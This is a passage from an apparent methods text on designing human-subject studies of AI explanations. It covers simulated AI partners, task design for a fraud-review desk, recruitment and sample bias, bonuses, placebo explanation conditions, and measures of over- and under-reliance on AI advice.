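The researchers suggest that reading an explanation takes attention away from building. Novices gained enough from a short phrase to make up for this, but experts gained little, perhaps because a cooperative robot was already doing what they expected. This is plausible and fits the result about one tree or two, but the evidence is weak. The researchers divided the participants after seeing the clusters, the groups were small, and the experts' slowdown only just reached statistical significance. However, the solo build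 came first, so the explanations couldn't have affected who counted as an expert.

Participants' opinions again did not match their performance. Across both groups, people rated the robot with the diagram as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, although the diagram had not made either group significantly faster. If the researchers had relied on these ratings, they would have recommended giving everyone the diagram.

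Reading an explanation takes attention away from the task, which should also be a problem in any job where the situation keeps changing while a person reads. This applies less directly to the fraud desk, where the purchase doesn't change and only the queue grows. The study also gives a good reason to measure skill before introducing an explanation, since an average over all 30 people could have hidden effects in opposite directions. It doesn't show that experts can do without explanations, because the researchers had tuned this robot to be easy to work with, which left little to warn people about. An expert whose partner regularly made bad decisions might find a warning useful. Paleja and colleagues limit their findings to teams whose members have different abilities, and they didn't test larger trees or vaguer phrases.

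### A real AI or a hidden experimenter

SmartBot, Other-Play and the Minecraft robot were all working software. A hidden experimenter can instead play the AI's part, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. Asiala and colleagues describe a project that used it with the commercial game *Overcooked! 2*, which can't connect to software agents. The method also lets researchers study a system, including whether its explanations would help, before anyone pays to build it.

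A hidden experimenter playing the AI can follow a script and make the same mistake at the same moment for every participant. Working software is harder to control in an interactive task because it responds to what people do, so two participants may see different behaviour from the same program. But the researcher then knows that software can behave that way. A person playing an AI uses common sense, guesses what participants mean and quietly repairs misunderstandings, so an explanation may look unnecessary only because the simulated AI was unusually accommodating.

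The more serious problem is that an experimenter standing in for an AI makes human mistakes. People misread a screen, get tired or forget what happened earlier, but they don't normally invent a convention in which a colour means "discard your fifth card". If an experimenter had secretly played Other-Play's part in Hanabi without knowing its conventions, the games would probably have gone more smoothly, and the researchers would have missed what annoyed people most. Human errors are a poor substitute in a study of whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. A better approach is to collect errors from a real model, even an early version, and have the experimenter reproduce them.

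Whether participants believe they are working with software depends on the task. In a game with restricted moves, people can't easily tell whether a person or a program is playing. Siu and colleagues mention an earlier Hanabi study by Liang and colleagues, in which people were more likely to mistake one rule-based program for a human. In conversation, a hidden experimenter reveals that they are human by typing slowly or understanding a joke. Participants who suspect this may be more polite or forgiving than they would be with software. The researcher can prepare common replies, add a constant delay, and ask participants at the end what they thought their partner was. Hiding the experimenter also deceives participants, so an ethics board will expect the researcher to justify the deception and tell them the truth afterwards.

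Language models have reduced the need for hidden experimenters, since they can discuss a task with a person and act in it through software. Hughes and Habli attribute the growing interest in human-AI teams in safety-critical fields partly to the conversational abilities of recent AI agents. A language-model teammate is a real AI system, so it makes the mistakes a real system would make. But it can respond differently to two people who say the same thing, and its provider may update it during a study. The researcher should fix the model version where possible and save all instructions and replies. Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should also measure how often the model makes mistakes. Conversation also brings back many of the social influences that Hanabi removes. People may like a teammate because it is polite and fluent, and may believe its explanations for the same reason. If the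 hypothesis concerns the content of an explanation, the researcher needs to keep the style the same in every condition.

### From a real job to a laboratory task

Suppose the merchant plans to expand its fraud system so that the system investigates some purchases itself, passes others to an analyst and accepts cases back from her. The developers want the system to explain why it is passing on a case, because they believe this will help analysts decide which cases to keep and which to return. A researcher has to turn this job into a task that people can do in a two-hour session.

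The researcher should start by watching analysts work on both busy and quiet shifts. She should record each time someone waits for the system, corrects it, asks a colleague or works around a rule. Because the new system doesn't exist yet, she also has to ask its developers what information it will have and what it will be able to do. She can compare the job with the planned experiment by answering the 12 questions in Hughes and Habli's checklist for each. The questions cover matters such as who leads, who communicates with whom, whether members could swap roles and how long the team lasts.

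From these notes she makes a list of dependencies and keeps the ones that the hypothesis concerns. An invented list might look like this.

| Dependency at the fraud desk | In the laboratory | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system passes cases to the analyst, who can return them | Keep | The explanation is meant to improve this decision |
| The system sees device records, and the analyst can contact the customer | Keep, with prepared written replies from customers | Without private information, neither would need the other |
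| The system changes what it passes on after analysts correct it | Keep, but make the change happen within one session | Analysts have to notice the change and adapt |
| A senior analyst takes the hardest cases | Replace with a fixed delay | The choice still has a cost, and the study needs fewer people |
| Two analysts share a queue | Leave out | The hypothesis concerns one analyst and the system |

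Before building anything, she should decide what good teamwork would look like in the data, as MazeWorld's developers did. Good teamwork here could mean returning a case that only device records can settle and keeping one that only the customer can explain. The task then has to include enough cases of both kinds, and the software has to record each decision and when it was made.

A pilot should check whether the task requires teamwork. The researcher can have a few people work with a partner that passes on cases at random, much as the Hanabi follow-up included a program that made random moves. If they do as well as people with the proper system, the task doesn't depend enough on cooperation. The researcher should also look for scores that bunch at the top or bottom, which leave no room for an explanation to help or harm. One lesson Asiala and colleagues draw from an abandoned US military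 testbed is that the task must be challenging enough to show an effect. The pilot should also measure how long people take to learn how the system behaves, so that the researcher can plan sessions that last well beyond that point.

Pilot studies can also do harm. When Paleja's team adjusted their robot to cooperate better, they may have removed some of the confusion that an explanation could have cleared up. If the merchant's real system will sometimes pass on cases for poor reasons, the laboratory version should too, even if pilot participants complain.

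Finally, analysts who had no part in the design should try the task and judge it. Asking them generally whether it feels realistic will mostly produce remarks about the screen. Asiala and colleagues describe a more precise scale by Arthur and colleagues, on which people rate each activity in a job from 1 to 5 for how much doing it well requires working with teammates. In earlier military research, different raters largely agreed, and they gave higher ratings to tasks designed to be more interdependent. The analysts could rate "deciding whether to return a case" once for their job and once for the laboratory version. A 5 at work and a 2 in the laboratory would mean that the task lacks an important part of the job's teamwork, although the ratings capture only how people perceive the work.

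The researcher should also ask what the analysts would have done differently at their own desks. If several say they would have checked with the colleague beside them before returning a case, she was wrong to leave out the second analyst and should put one back before recruiting participants.

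## Recruiting participants and keeping them engaged

A researcher recruiting for a human study has to balance internal validity, participant diversity and engagement. In a quiet laboratory, she can give everyone the same instructions and check whether they follow them, but most participants will live or study nearby. A website reaches a wider range of people, but some will be distracted by things like television while they answer. A game in a public place can hold people's attention, but visitors talk to each other and leave when they like.

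The conflict is less severe than it looks, because researchers can randomly assign participants almost anywhere. If chance decides which festival visitors see an explanation, noise and interruptions will affect both groups about equally. They make a real benefit harder to detect but rarely create a false one. Dropouts are more dangerous because they can make the groups differ. If an explanation takes a long time to read and people in a hurry give up, the group that sees it will end up with more patient people. Any advantage that group shows may then come from patience, so researchers should report how many people dropped out of each group.

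### Where participants come from

Hamid and colleagues compared their two tic-tac-toe explanation systems in a university laboratory. They advertised on campus, excluded anyone who had taken an AI course, and invited 110 eligible people, 69 of whom took part. The laboratory setting let them give everyone a 25-minute tutorial and keep them for two hours. The participants came from 39 college majors, but 52 were current students and 47 were under 30. People came in groups of two to six, and the researchers randomly assigned whole sessions, rather than individuals, to one system or the other. A helpful question in one tutorial could therefore affect everyone in the room, and with only 17 sessions, such differences may not balance out between the two systems.

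Paid platforms make larger samples practical. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) recruited 302 people in the US through Prolific to judge hotel reviews for half an hour. Participants earned an average of $33 an hour including bonuses, or about $5,000 in total before platform fees. Everyone saw the same kind of screen, but the researchers couldn't check what else was on participants' desks.

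Unpaid volunteers cost less per person and may come from many more countries. LabintheWild, a website for experiments with such volunteers, was built to reach people outside the usual Western samples. Volunteers take part out of curiosity, so the task has to be short and enjoyable. Nothing stops them from leaving halfway, as players on the Hanabi website often did.

Public events also depend on people's curiosity, but the researcher can meet the participants. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) turned an experiment on AI advice about mushrooms into a game at an Austrian art festival. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's account of the project, reports that 466 visitors came in three days and 328 provided usable data.

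Professionals have knowledge that a short tutorial cannot supply. Jesus and colleagues tested their explanations with the merchant's fraud analysts, who already knew what a suspicious order looks like. Such studies are usually small, and access to professionals is hard to arrange. An easier compromise is to ask professionals what they would do. Haduong and Smith describe a survey by Gazit and colleagues of managers with real responsibilities, but point out that it relied on the managers' own reports of their behaviour rather than direct observation.

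| | University laboratory | Paid platform | Unpaid online volunteers | Public event | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Hamid and colleagues, tic-tac-toe | Haduong and Smith, hotel reviews | Players on a Hanabi website | Leichtmann and colleagues, mushrooms | Jesus and colleagues, fraud review |
| Sample size | 69 | 302 | Depends on how many visitors the site attracts | 328 usable out of 466 | Often very small (a median of 8 in Nadeem and colleagues' security review) |
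| Control | High | Moderate: same screen, unknown surroundings | Low: people can leave at any time | Moderate: staff are present, but so are friends and noise | High in a test session, lower during normal work |
| Range of people | Mostly students | Wide in age and education, often from one country | Potentially very wide, but self-selected | Whoever attends the event | Narrow, but they are the intended users |
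| Motivation | Payment or interest | Payment | Curiosity | Fun | Professional responsibility |
| Expertise | Low without training | Usually low and hard to check | Varied and often unknown | Varied, with little time to test it | High |
| Main cost | Staff time | Payments and fees | Building something people want to do | Building and staffing the event | Hours away from the job |

### Whom the samples leave out

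*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers with XAI user studies from 2012 to mid-2022. Of these, 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size. Acceptable reasons were a statistical calculation, a limited budget or, for interviews, reaching the point at which people stopped saying anything new. None of the 27 purely qualitative papers gave the last of these reasons. Only 11 of the 220 papers described their work as preliminary, which might have excused the lack of a reason.

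Despite this, 150 papers (68.2%) drew conclusions that went beyond the people studied, such as "users prefer short explanations" instead of "our participants preferred short explanations." A single broad claim was enough to count a paper, so the figure probably includes some loose wording as well as real overreach. But 127 of the 150 also gave no reason for their sample size, which leaves readers little basis for judging the broad claims.

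Peters and Carman found no significant evidence that quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061). This result is fragile, because the difference became significant (p = 0.027) when they left out papers that weren't peer-reviewed. A larger sample also wouldn't necessarily justify a broader claim, since even a thousand computer science students would be a poor guide to how fraud analysts behave.

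Researchers also often failed to check whether their lay participants lacked technical expertise. Peters and Carman found no sign that anyone had asked about technical background in 107 of the 152 papers that tested only lay users. Some people on paid platforms are programmers, who may have already seen many feature lists or heat maps.

Their second analysis, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024), looked at where the participants in 206 papers came from. It used the same database search, so it isn't independent confirmation of the first. Ninety-nine papers (48.1%) didn't give a country or region. Of the other 107, 87 (81.3%) had only participants from countries that psychologists call WEIRD, meaning Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Eleven had mixed samples, and nine had only participants from non-WEIRD countries. The most common country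 was the US (53 papers), followed by the UK (13) and Germany (12).

The 81.3% figure covers only the papers that reported this information. Across all 206 papers, the share with exclusively Western samples could be anywhere from 42%, if every paper that didn't report it included non-Western participants, to 90%, if none did. The true figure is probably towards the upper end, because 60 of the papers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid platform whose workers are mostly American.

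This would distort the results if people in different countries respond differently to explanations, and Peters and Carman argue that they may. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to explain what someone does by that person's character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often mention roles, norms and circumstances. For example, an American might say that a nurse helped a patient because she is kind, while someone from one of the other countries might say that she did it because it is her job. Most of the XAI studies tested explanations of what happens inside the model, sometimes in phrases like "the classifier thinks". An exercise app might explain that it recommends a task because it "thinks" the task matches the user's level. Peters and Carman suggest that the explanation could instead cite what suited most other users at that level.

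This is a good hypothesis, but Peters and Carman acknowledge that no paper in their collection had tested it. People may not explain a program's behavior the way they explain a nurse's. Countries also contain many kinds of people, and Peters and Carman warn against treating a nation as a single culture. Their stronger finding is that 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%) gave no indication that culture could limit their conclusions. Most of the 34 literature reviews they checked didn't mention this either.

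They recommend recruiting through Prolific or LabintheWild, reporting participants' backgrounds, and stating which populations the results should apply to. More diversity isn't always better, though. If all the merchant's analysts work in one city, the merchant would learn less from a sample spanning 30 countries than from its own staff. A company selling the same panel to merchants around the world would need the broader sample.

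### When lay participants are good enough

Lay people are the right participants when they are the intended users. *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (Haduong, 2025) takes this approach in a study of AI systems that answer questions about recipes. Anyone who cooks can judge whether a wrong answer would ruin dinner or make someone ill. Lay participants are also adequate for questions that don't depend on professional knowledge, such as whether people can tell which end of a colour scale means "more important".

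Expertise matters when people need it to check the AI. Hamid and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation on different tasks. When participants felt they knew the subject, two of the explanations improved their measured understanding of the model, and all four made them feel they understood it better. On a task they knew less about, none of the explanations helped. Researchers who tested only novices might have concluded that the explanations were useless. But explanations can also slow experts down, as they did in Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft study.

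The first mushroom experiment seems to suggest otherwise. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2022) expected people who knew more about mushrooms or AI to make better decisions, but found no such effect. The participants came from the general public, so few of them may have had serious expertise. The result also doesn't show whether explanations help experts as much as beginners. Testing that would require comparing the benefit at different levels of knowledge.

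Another mushroom project recruited specialists but missed the chance to make that comparison. According to *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024), participants used explanations to classify three mushrooms as edible or inedible, but the mycology experts did not do this task. Expert comments can reveal that an explanation highlights the wrong part of a mushroom, but not whether experts would make better decisions with it.

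Researchers should test participants' expertise instead of asking them to rate it. When Shymanski and colleagues taught chess tactics, they found no evidence that people's ratings of their own skill matched their performance. Leichtmann's team worked with mycologists to write a short test on mushrooms, with questions ranging from easy to very hard, and tried it on friends and relatives first. At the merchant, a researcher could ask each participant to review ten old purchases without the AI, which would also show how much each person could improve.

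### Low stakes and boredom

Even participants with the right knowledge may not use it if they gain little from a correct answer. Suppose a platform pays 10 cents for each correct decision about a purchase, and the AI is right 75% of the time. Someone who always accepts the AI's advice earns 7.5 cents per purchase on average. If reading the explanation would raise her accuracy to 80%, she would earn another half a cent per purchase. If each explanation takes 20 seconds to read, that is 90 cents an hour, so a participant who wants to make money should skip the explanations.

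A researcher might then report that people rely too much on AI, when the participants were responding sensibly to how they were paid. A fraud analyst has much more reason to read the panel, because accepting a bad score could cost the merchant hundreds of dollars and she could have to explain the mistake to a manager.

Boredom has a similar effect, and it grows during a session. People who study the first five explanations may stop looking by the fifteenth. Some people also need more reason to look at all. Hamid and colleagues cite a study by Millecamp and colleagues in which people who enjoy thinking hard sought out explanations, while others did so mainly when a recommendation surprised them or they were looking for something specific. Volunteers on an experiment website may well include a higher proportion of people who enjoy thinking hard than an office does.

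But real work is often boring too. An analyst who has seen 10,000 panels may barely glance at the next one. A lively 20-minute experiment can lead researchers to overestimate how carefully she will read it, and a dull, badly paid one can lead them to underestimate it. Researchers should aim for the level of attention people have at work, even when it is lower than they would like.

Haduong and Smith tested what happens when participants have more to lose or less time. Each of the 302 participants judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people normally get right only about 55% of the time. They judged each review first alone and then again after seeing an AI classifier's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right about half of them. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw LIME's highlighting of important words, and a third read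 an explanation from ChatGPT, which had no information about how the classifier worked and could have justified either verdict.

For eight reviews, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For another eight, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. For the remaining eight, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra effort doesn't help much when people don't know what to look for, and several participants admitted to guessing.

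The time limit did more harm. Participants had 30 seconds per review but took only about 20, compared with about 30 in the other conditions, and their accuracy fell slightly. Those with explanations accepted less of the AI's good advice and more of its bad advice, and both changes were statistically significant for the group with ChatGPT's explanations. Rushing seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith instead attribute the changes to anxious people relying more on the AI, and one participant reported that they "just went with it", but people who simply copied the AI more often would also have accepted more of its good advice.

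The effect of the possible loss also depended on the explanation. It made people with LIME more willing to accept good advice and people with ChatGPT's explanations less willing. These differences shouldn't guide the choice of explanation, because they were small and the researchers did not correct the reported p-values for the number of comparisons. They do suggest that a ranking of explanations under one payment rule may not hold under another. Everyone in the experiment could earn a bonus, so the results don't show how people behave when they're paid a flat fee, as in many online studies.

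### How bonuses change behaviour

A bonus gives participants a goal, which may differ from what the researcher wants to measure. If a participant gains 50 cents for each correct review and loses 80 cents for each wrong one, she must be right about 62% of the time to break even. At 55%, she would lose eight or nine cents per review on average. If the study had included an escalate button, cautious people could have used it constantly to avoid losses, whatever they thought of the explanation. A guaranteed wage of $20 an hour protected participants from serious losses, which was fair to them but reduced the pressure they were under.

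On the fraud desk, a bonus for each correct decision would reward people for approving everything, since most purchases in the review band are legitimate. A better rule would deduct from the bonus according to what each error costs the merchant. The researcher should explain the rule with examples, since a bonus won't motivate participants who don't understand it.

In a pilot, Shymanski and colleagues found that their bonus gave people who made a mistake no reason to think carefully about the rest of a chess puzzle, because it paid only for puzzles solved without errors. They changed the rule so that each mistake took away 20% of the puzzle's bonus. This helped with the first few mistakes, but after five, people again had no bonus left to lose.

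Many people still guessed or gave up. The researchers removed attempts that were unfinished, lasted longer than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This cut the test data from 371 attempts by 97 people to 208 attempts by 70. Of the 31 people who had received empty explanations, 25 remained, but only 25 of the 37 who had received useful ones did.

Filtering like this can undo random assignment. A useful explanation should prevent mistakes, so removing people for making mistakes removes part of the effect being measured. The significant advantage of useful over empty explanations came from the filtered data, and it would be more convincing if it also held with everyone included. It is safer to exclude people based on a check they take before seeing any explanation, and to publish the results with and without the exclusions.

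### Making the task worth doing

Researchers can also motivate people by giving them a task they enjoy. Haduong argues in the thesis that people behave more realistically when a task absorbs them and they want to do it well. To make such tasks easier to build, Haduong and colleagues developed CPS-TaskForge, which generates tower-defence games. In these games, a team spends a limited supply of gold on towers that stop enemies from reaching its base. Researchers can change team size, what each player knows, how players communicate and how much time they have.

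Haduong tested the game with 42 people in 12 teams. Each player controlled different kinds of tower, so teammates had reason to consult each other. Teams played each of three levels three times in a 90-minute session, and players were paid $20 an hour. Teams had names and could see their scores on a leaderboard. In comments afterwards, 43% of players called the game fun, and nobody complained that it was tedious.

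The trial also showed that team studies can need many more participants than end up in the analysis. Haduong used the first four teams to adjust the difficulty and dropped another team because one member left early, whereas an individual study would have lost only that person's data. Seven teams remained for analysis.

The trial supports the claim that people enjoy the game, but it didn't test whether enjoyment makes their behaviour more realistic, because it had no dull version for comparison and no AI teammate. About nine in ten participants were students, so the game didn't broaden the sample either. Two teams also spent more gold in later rounds, even though they had already won and the scoring rewarded saving it. Haduong thinks they misunderstood the goal. People can be absorbed in a game while pursuing a different goal from the one the researcher is measuring, so it is worth asking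 them partway through what they are trying to achieve.

### Mushrooms online and at a festival

The mushroom studies come closer to a test of engagement, because the same team ran similar experiments online and in an artificial forest. The researchers chose mushrooms because a mistake could be deadly and because many people in Austria and Germany have picked them. Participants used an invented phone app called Forestly, which showed a real image-recognition model's ranked guesses at the species and whether each species was edible. Participants then judged whether the mushroom was edible and said whether they would pick it.

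In the first study, 410 people took part online. Half received a short lesson on how the AI worked. Within each half, some people saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw explanations in the form of photographs of similar mushrooms and a heat map made with Grad-CAM. Leichtmann and colleagues found that people with explanations made better decisions and trusted the AI more appropriately, but that the lesson made no detectable difference.

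For the festival, the team built a forest from 80 potted plants and about 30 large branches, with birdsong, running water and the smell of fir trees. Visitors carried tablets, searched for model mushrooms and scanned a code on each one to see the app's advice. Because visitors had limited time, the team dropped the lesson, shortened the knowledge tests and used only ten mushrooms. At the end, visitors learned from the game how their mushroom stew had turned out.

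The researchers gave up a good deal of control by running the study at a festival of art and technology. Some visitors played together, including parents with children, and others left before finishing. The researchers excluded the data from both groups, which accounts for the 138 missing participants. Visitors could also hear and watch each other, and people who attend such a festival are probably more curious about AI than most. The researchers kept the most important control, though, by giving some visitors the explanations and others only the AI's predictions.

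Visitors with explanations again made significantly more correct decisions, although the stakes were still imaginary. The benefit to decisions therefore persisted in very different circumstances, which is more useful to an app designer than repeating the online study would have been. Some of the online findings about people's trust in the app and their ratings of it did not hold up. Because the setting, the participants, the number of mushrooms and the game all changed at once, the festival study can't show which change was responsible, or whether immersion made people behave differently.

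The festival also gave the researchers informal feedback, which the first online study had not. Most visitors who had seen the explanations said they had looked mainly at the photographs of similar mushrooms, and many seemed to struggle with the heat map. These remarks were weak evidence, but they gave the researchers a good question for a controlled experiment. The team then tested the types of explanation separately in a third study of 501 people online, and the photographs helped most.

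### Answers from AI

Participants in online studies can now paste questions into a chatbot or have software complete the whole study for them, a problem that older advice on recruiting doesn't address. Peters and Carman recommend Prolific over Mechanical Turk partly because a 2017 comparison found Prolific's participants more honest and attentive. That comparison was made five years before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show how either platform performs today.

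A chatbot does particular harm in a study of AI advice, because it gives the participant a second adviser that the researcher doesn't know about. Suppose a share $c$ of people in both groups let a chatbot make their decisions, and it ignores the explanation. If the explanation really improves accuracy by $d$ points, the study will find an average improvement of

$$d_{\text{observed}} = (1 - c)\,d$$

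If a fifth of the participants used a chatbot, a real benefit of ten points would look like eight. The error could be larger, and in either direction, if participants also gave the chatbot the explanation or if one group used it more than the other. Participants who get no explanation have more reason to look for help elsewhere, which could make a useful explanation appear worthless.

It is hard to know how often participants use chatbots to answer, since a good answer from a chatbot can leave the same record as one from a person. Common safeguards offer limited protection. Haduong and Smith required a 95% approval rate on earlier tasks and rejected anyone who failed both of their attention checks. But earlier clients may have approved someone's work because a chatbot wrote it well, and attention checks usually ask people to follow a written instruction, which language models do easily. Fluent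 answers to open questions are also no longer a sign of effort.

Other checks should be harder to defeat, although none is reliable alone. Researchers can record how long people take and whether they switch windows or paste text. This catches careless copying, but not someone who reads the answer from a second device. Researchers can also use a task that changes in response to each action, which is harder to hand over to a chatbot than a page of questions. At the end, they can ask people whether they used AI, after promising that the answer won't affect their pay. Some will lie, but even a few who admit it can show that the problem exists.

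The most informative check is to have some participants do the same task under supervision, in a laboratory or on a video call. If the supervised participants are much less accurate, slower and more varied in their answers, the unsupervised data are suspect. If the results are similar, the researcher can be somewhat reassured, though being watched also makes people try harder. Laboratories and public events now have an advantage because staff can see who is answering.

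### Spending one budget

Suppose a researcher has $6,000 to test whether the fraud panel helps people override the forest when its score is misleading. She could spend it all on one kind of participant. The costs below are invented but plausible and include fees and staff.

| Plan | What $6,000 buys | What it could show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid platform | 300 people for half an hour, at $20 each | Whether people with little training override more bad scores with the panel, and whether this varies with their background | Whether analysts, who know more and have more at stake, would benefit |
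| University laboratory | 100 people for two hours, at $60 each | Whether people learn to use the panel with practice, without help from a chatbot | Whether the result holds for people other than students, or for trained analysts |
| Fraud analysts | 10 analysts for eight hours, at $75 an hour | Whether these analysts make better decisions on realistic purchases | Whether analysts elsewhere would benefit, and how much depends on a few individuals |

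The analysts are the best choice if the merchant only wants to know whether to keep the panel. If each reviews 30 purchases an hour, the study will produce 2,400 decisions. But these come from only ten people, so one unusually good or stubborn analyst could have a large influence on the results. If the panel doesn't help them, having so few people to compare will also make it hard to find out why.

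She could instead split the money between 150 people on the platform and five analysts. She would run the platform study first to look for basic failures, such as people reading red as safe or ignoring the panel, so that she could fix these before using any of the analysts' time. She shouldn't use the platform study to choose between two decent panels, because the one that helps beginners most may not be the one that helps analysts.

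Both groups should review some of the same purchases. If the panel helps the beginners but not the analysts, the analysts may already know what it shows. If it helps only the analysts, using it may require knowledge that the beginners lack. These explanations would be guesses, because the groups also differ in pay and surroundings, but she could test them by giving a few beginners more training.

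Each study can make up for the other's weaknesses only where it doesn't share them. The platform study has enough people to show how much individuals vary, and the analyst study has participants with the knowledge and experience that the platform participants lack. But if the card's history is missing from the screen in both studies, agreement between their results won't show that the panel helps analysts who can see that history.

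## Comparison conditions, measures and sample size

Suppose people using the fraud panel approve or reject purchases correctly 78% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret unless we know how accurate they are without the panel and how accurate the forest is alone. It also doesn't rule out that a panel of random features would have worked just as well.

### What each comparison isolates

A full experiment has five conditions, all using the same purchases. The accuracy figures in this table are invented.

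| Condition | Accuracy | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | Whether the AI helps people at all |
| AI alone | 80% | Whether people add anything to the AI |
| Person with the AI's output | 75% | Whether the explanation adds anything to the output |
| Person with the output and a placebo explanation | 77% | Whether the content of the explanation matters |
| Person with the output and the real explanation | 78% | How well people do with the complete system |

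People with the panel do eight points better than people working alone, but five of those points come from the score. The panel adds the other three, and a placebo adds two, so the panel's content accounts for only one. A researcher who ran only the first and last conditions could truthfully report an eight-point gain without knowing how little of it came from the explanation. The merchant would also get more decisions right by leaving people out, since the forest alone scores 80%.

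The AI-alone condition needs no participants, so there is little reason to leave it out. Before looking at the answers, the researcher should choose the score above which the forest rejects a purchase, because choosing the best cut-off afterwards makes the AI look better than it is.

Buçinca and colleagues included every condition except the placebo in their experiment on the fat content of meals. The AI's recommendation raised accuracy by 22 points, and the explanations added only another six. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and colleagues (2020) also found that AI predictions made people more accurate on two real datasets, but that adding explanations had no significant effect.

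A researcher who can't run every condition should keep the two that differ only in the explanation. She could measure how well people do alone in a short test at the start, and run the output-only condition first as a pilot. Guo and colleagues recommend such a pilot because it shows what information people are missing. When they re-analysed an experiment on judging the sentiment of texts, they found that the explanations contained little that would have improved people's decisions, which helps explain why people barely improved. A pilot might have led the researchers to choose a different explanation.

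### Placebo explanations

A placebo version of the fraud panel could list six random features, with red and green also assigned at random. It should match the real panel in length and layout, because a longer panel might make people spend more time on each purchase, which could improve their decisions whatever the panel contained.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used random attributions as a placebo with 796 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers had to choose the more accurate of two models, a task on which guessing would average 50%. They chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with the placebo, so SHAP's advantage was 11.6 points over guessing but only 6.8 over the placebo. With attributions from ridge regression, a simple linear model often called readable, they were right 50.9% of the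 time. Without a placebo, the study would have shown that ridge attributions were barely better than guessing, but not that people did about four points better with random ones. Choosing between models is closer to a developer's job than an analyst's, so these figures don't show how much SHAP would help on the fraud desk.

Newer studies show why an experiment with placebo explanations still needs a condition without explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people on Prolific to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. During practice, one group got no explanations, another got placebo explanations, and a third got useful explanations written by the researchers. All three groups then did ten test cases without explanations.

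People who had received useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but their advantage over the group without explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). They earned significantly larger bonuses than both groups, so whether the explanations beat having none depended on the measure. Both measures were based on the same answers, but very large errors counted for less in the bonus than in the average error, because an answer four years out earned nothing, the same as one eight years out.

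The same team's chess study had a similar result. Useful explanations led to better test scores than placebos, but not significantly better scores than no explanations. Using only one of these control groups would have given a misleadingly simple answer. One possible reason for the result is that the placebos did harm. During practice, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations, but its average fell by 21% in the test, while the average for the group with useful explanations stayed about level. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the placebos gave people confidence without teaching them anything. The group without explanations also had an unfair advantage, because each explanation temporarily blurred the rest of the screen and the scores rewarded speed.

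Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a placebo test with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of people. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. They were right 47.9% of the time with the correct written explanation, 45.8% with a mismatched one and 45.0% with none, but having any text made them more confident. Because no people were tested, this is only a good hypothesis for a human study.

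People can also respond to the mere belief that an AI is helping them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found that telling participants an AI was adapting a task's difficulty, when nothing was changing, could alter their expectations and ratings. A later experiment, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), found that people kept their high expectations of a sham AI even when the researchers described it negatively. Warning participants not to expect much is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. It is safer to describe the system to every group in the same words, so that no single group is told it is trying out a new AI panel.

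### Accuracy, time and cost

Accuracy treats all errors alike, so it can hide large differences in cost. Suppose two analysts each review 100 purchases and make 22 errors. The first misses four frauds and blocks 18 honest customers, while the second misses 12 frauds and blocks ten honest customers. If a missed fraud costs $300 and a blocked customer $20, the first analyst's errors cost $1,560 and the second's cost $3,800. If a panel led the second analyst to make the same errors as the first, accuracy would stay the same, but a cost-weighted measure, like the lost revenue that Amarasinghe and colleagues used, would show the improvement. The merchant should set the costs before the experiment, because the choice of weights can determine which condition scores best.

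Time matters because a slower analyst leaves a longer queue. Researchers should report it separately from accuracy, since people can usually trade one for the other. Shymanski's team combined them in the chess study by scoring each puzzle as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

Someone who made twice as many moves in half the time got the same score. That may be reasonable for a chess puzzle, but on the fraud desk such a score would not distinguish a careful analyst from a hasty one.

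### Measuring appropriate reliance

Accuracy also can't show whether people follow the AI when they should. In the invented example, someone who always copied the forest would be right 80% of the time, compared with 78% for people using the panel. A panel that made people stop thinking could therefore raise their accuracy.

Researchers often measure reliance in more detail by asking people to decide both before and after seeing the AI's advice. The table shows how 100 purchases could produce the 78%, assuming that the person and the AI make errors independently and that the AI only recommends approving or rejecting.

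| First decision | AI's advice | Purchases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **78** |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept. Here the AI was wrong 20 times and the person ended up wrong in 14 of those cases, so over-reliance is 70%. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that people reject. Here the person rejected 8 of 80 correct pieces of advice, so under-reliance is 10%.

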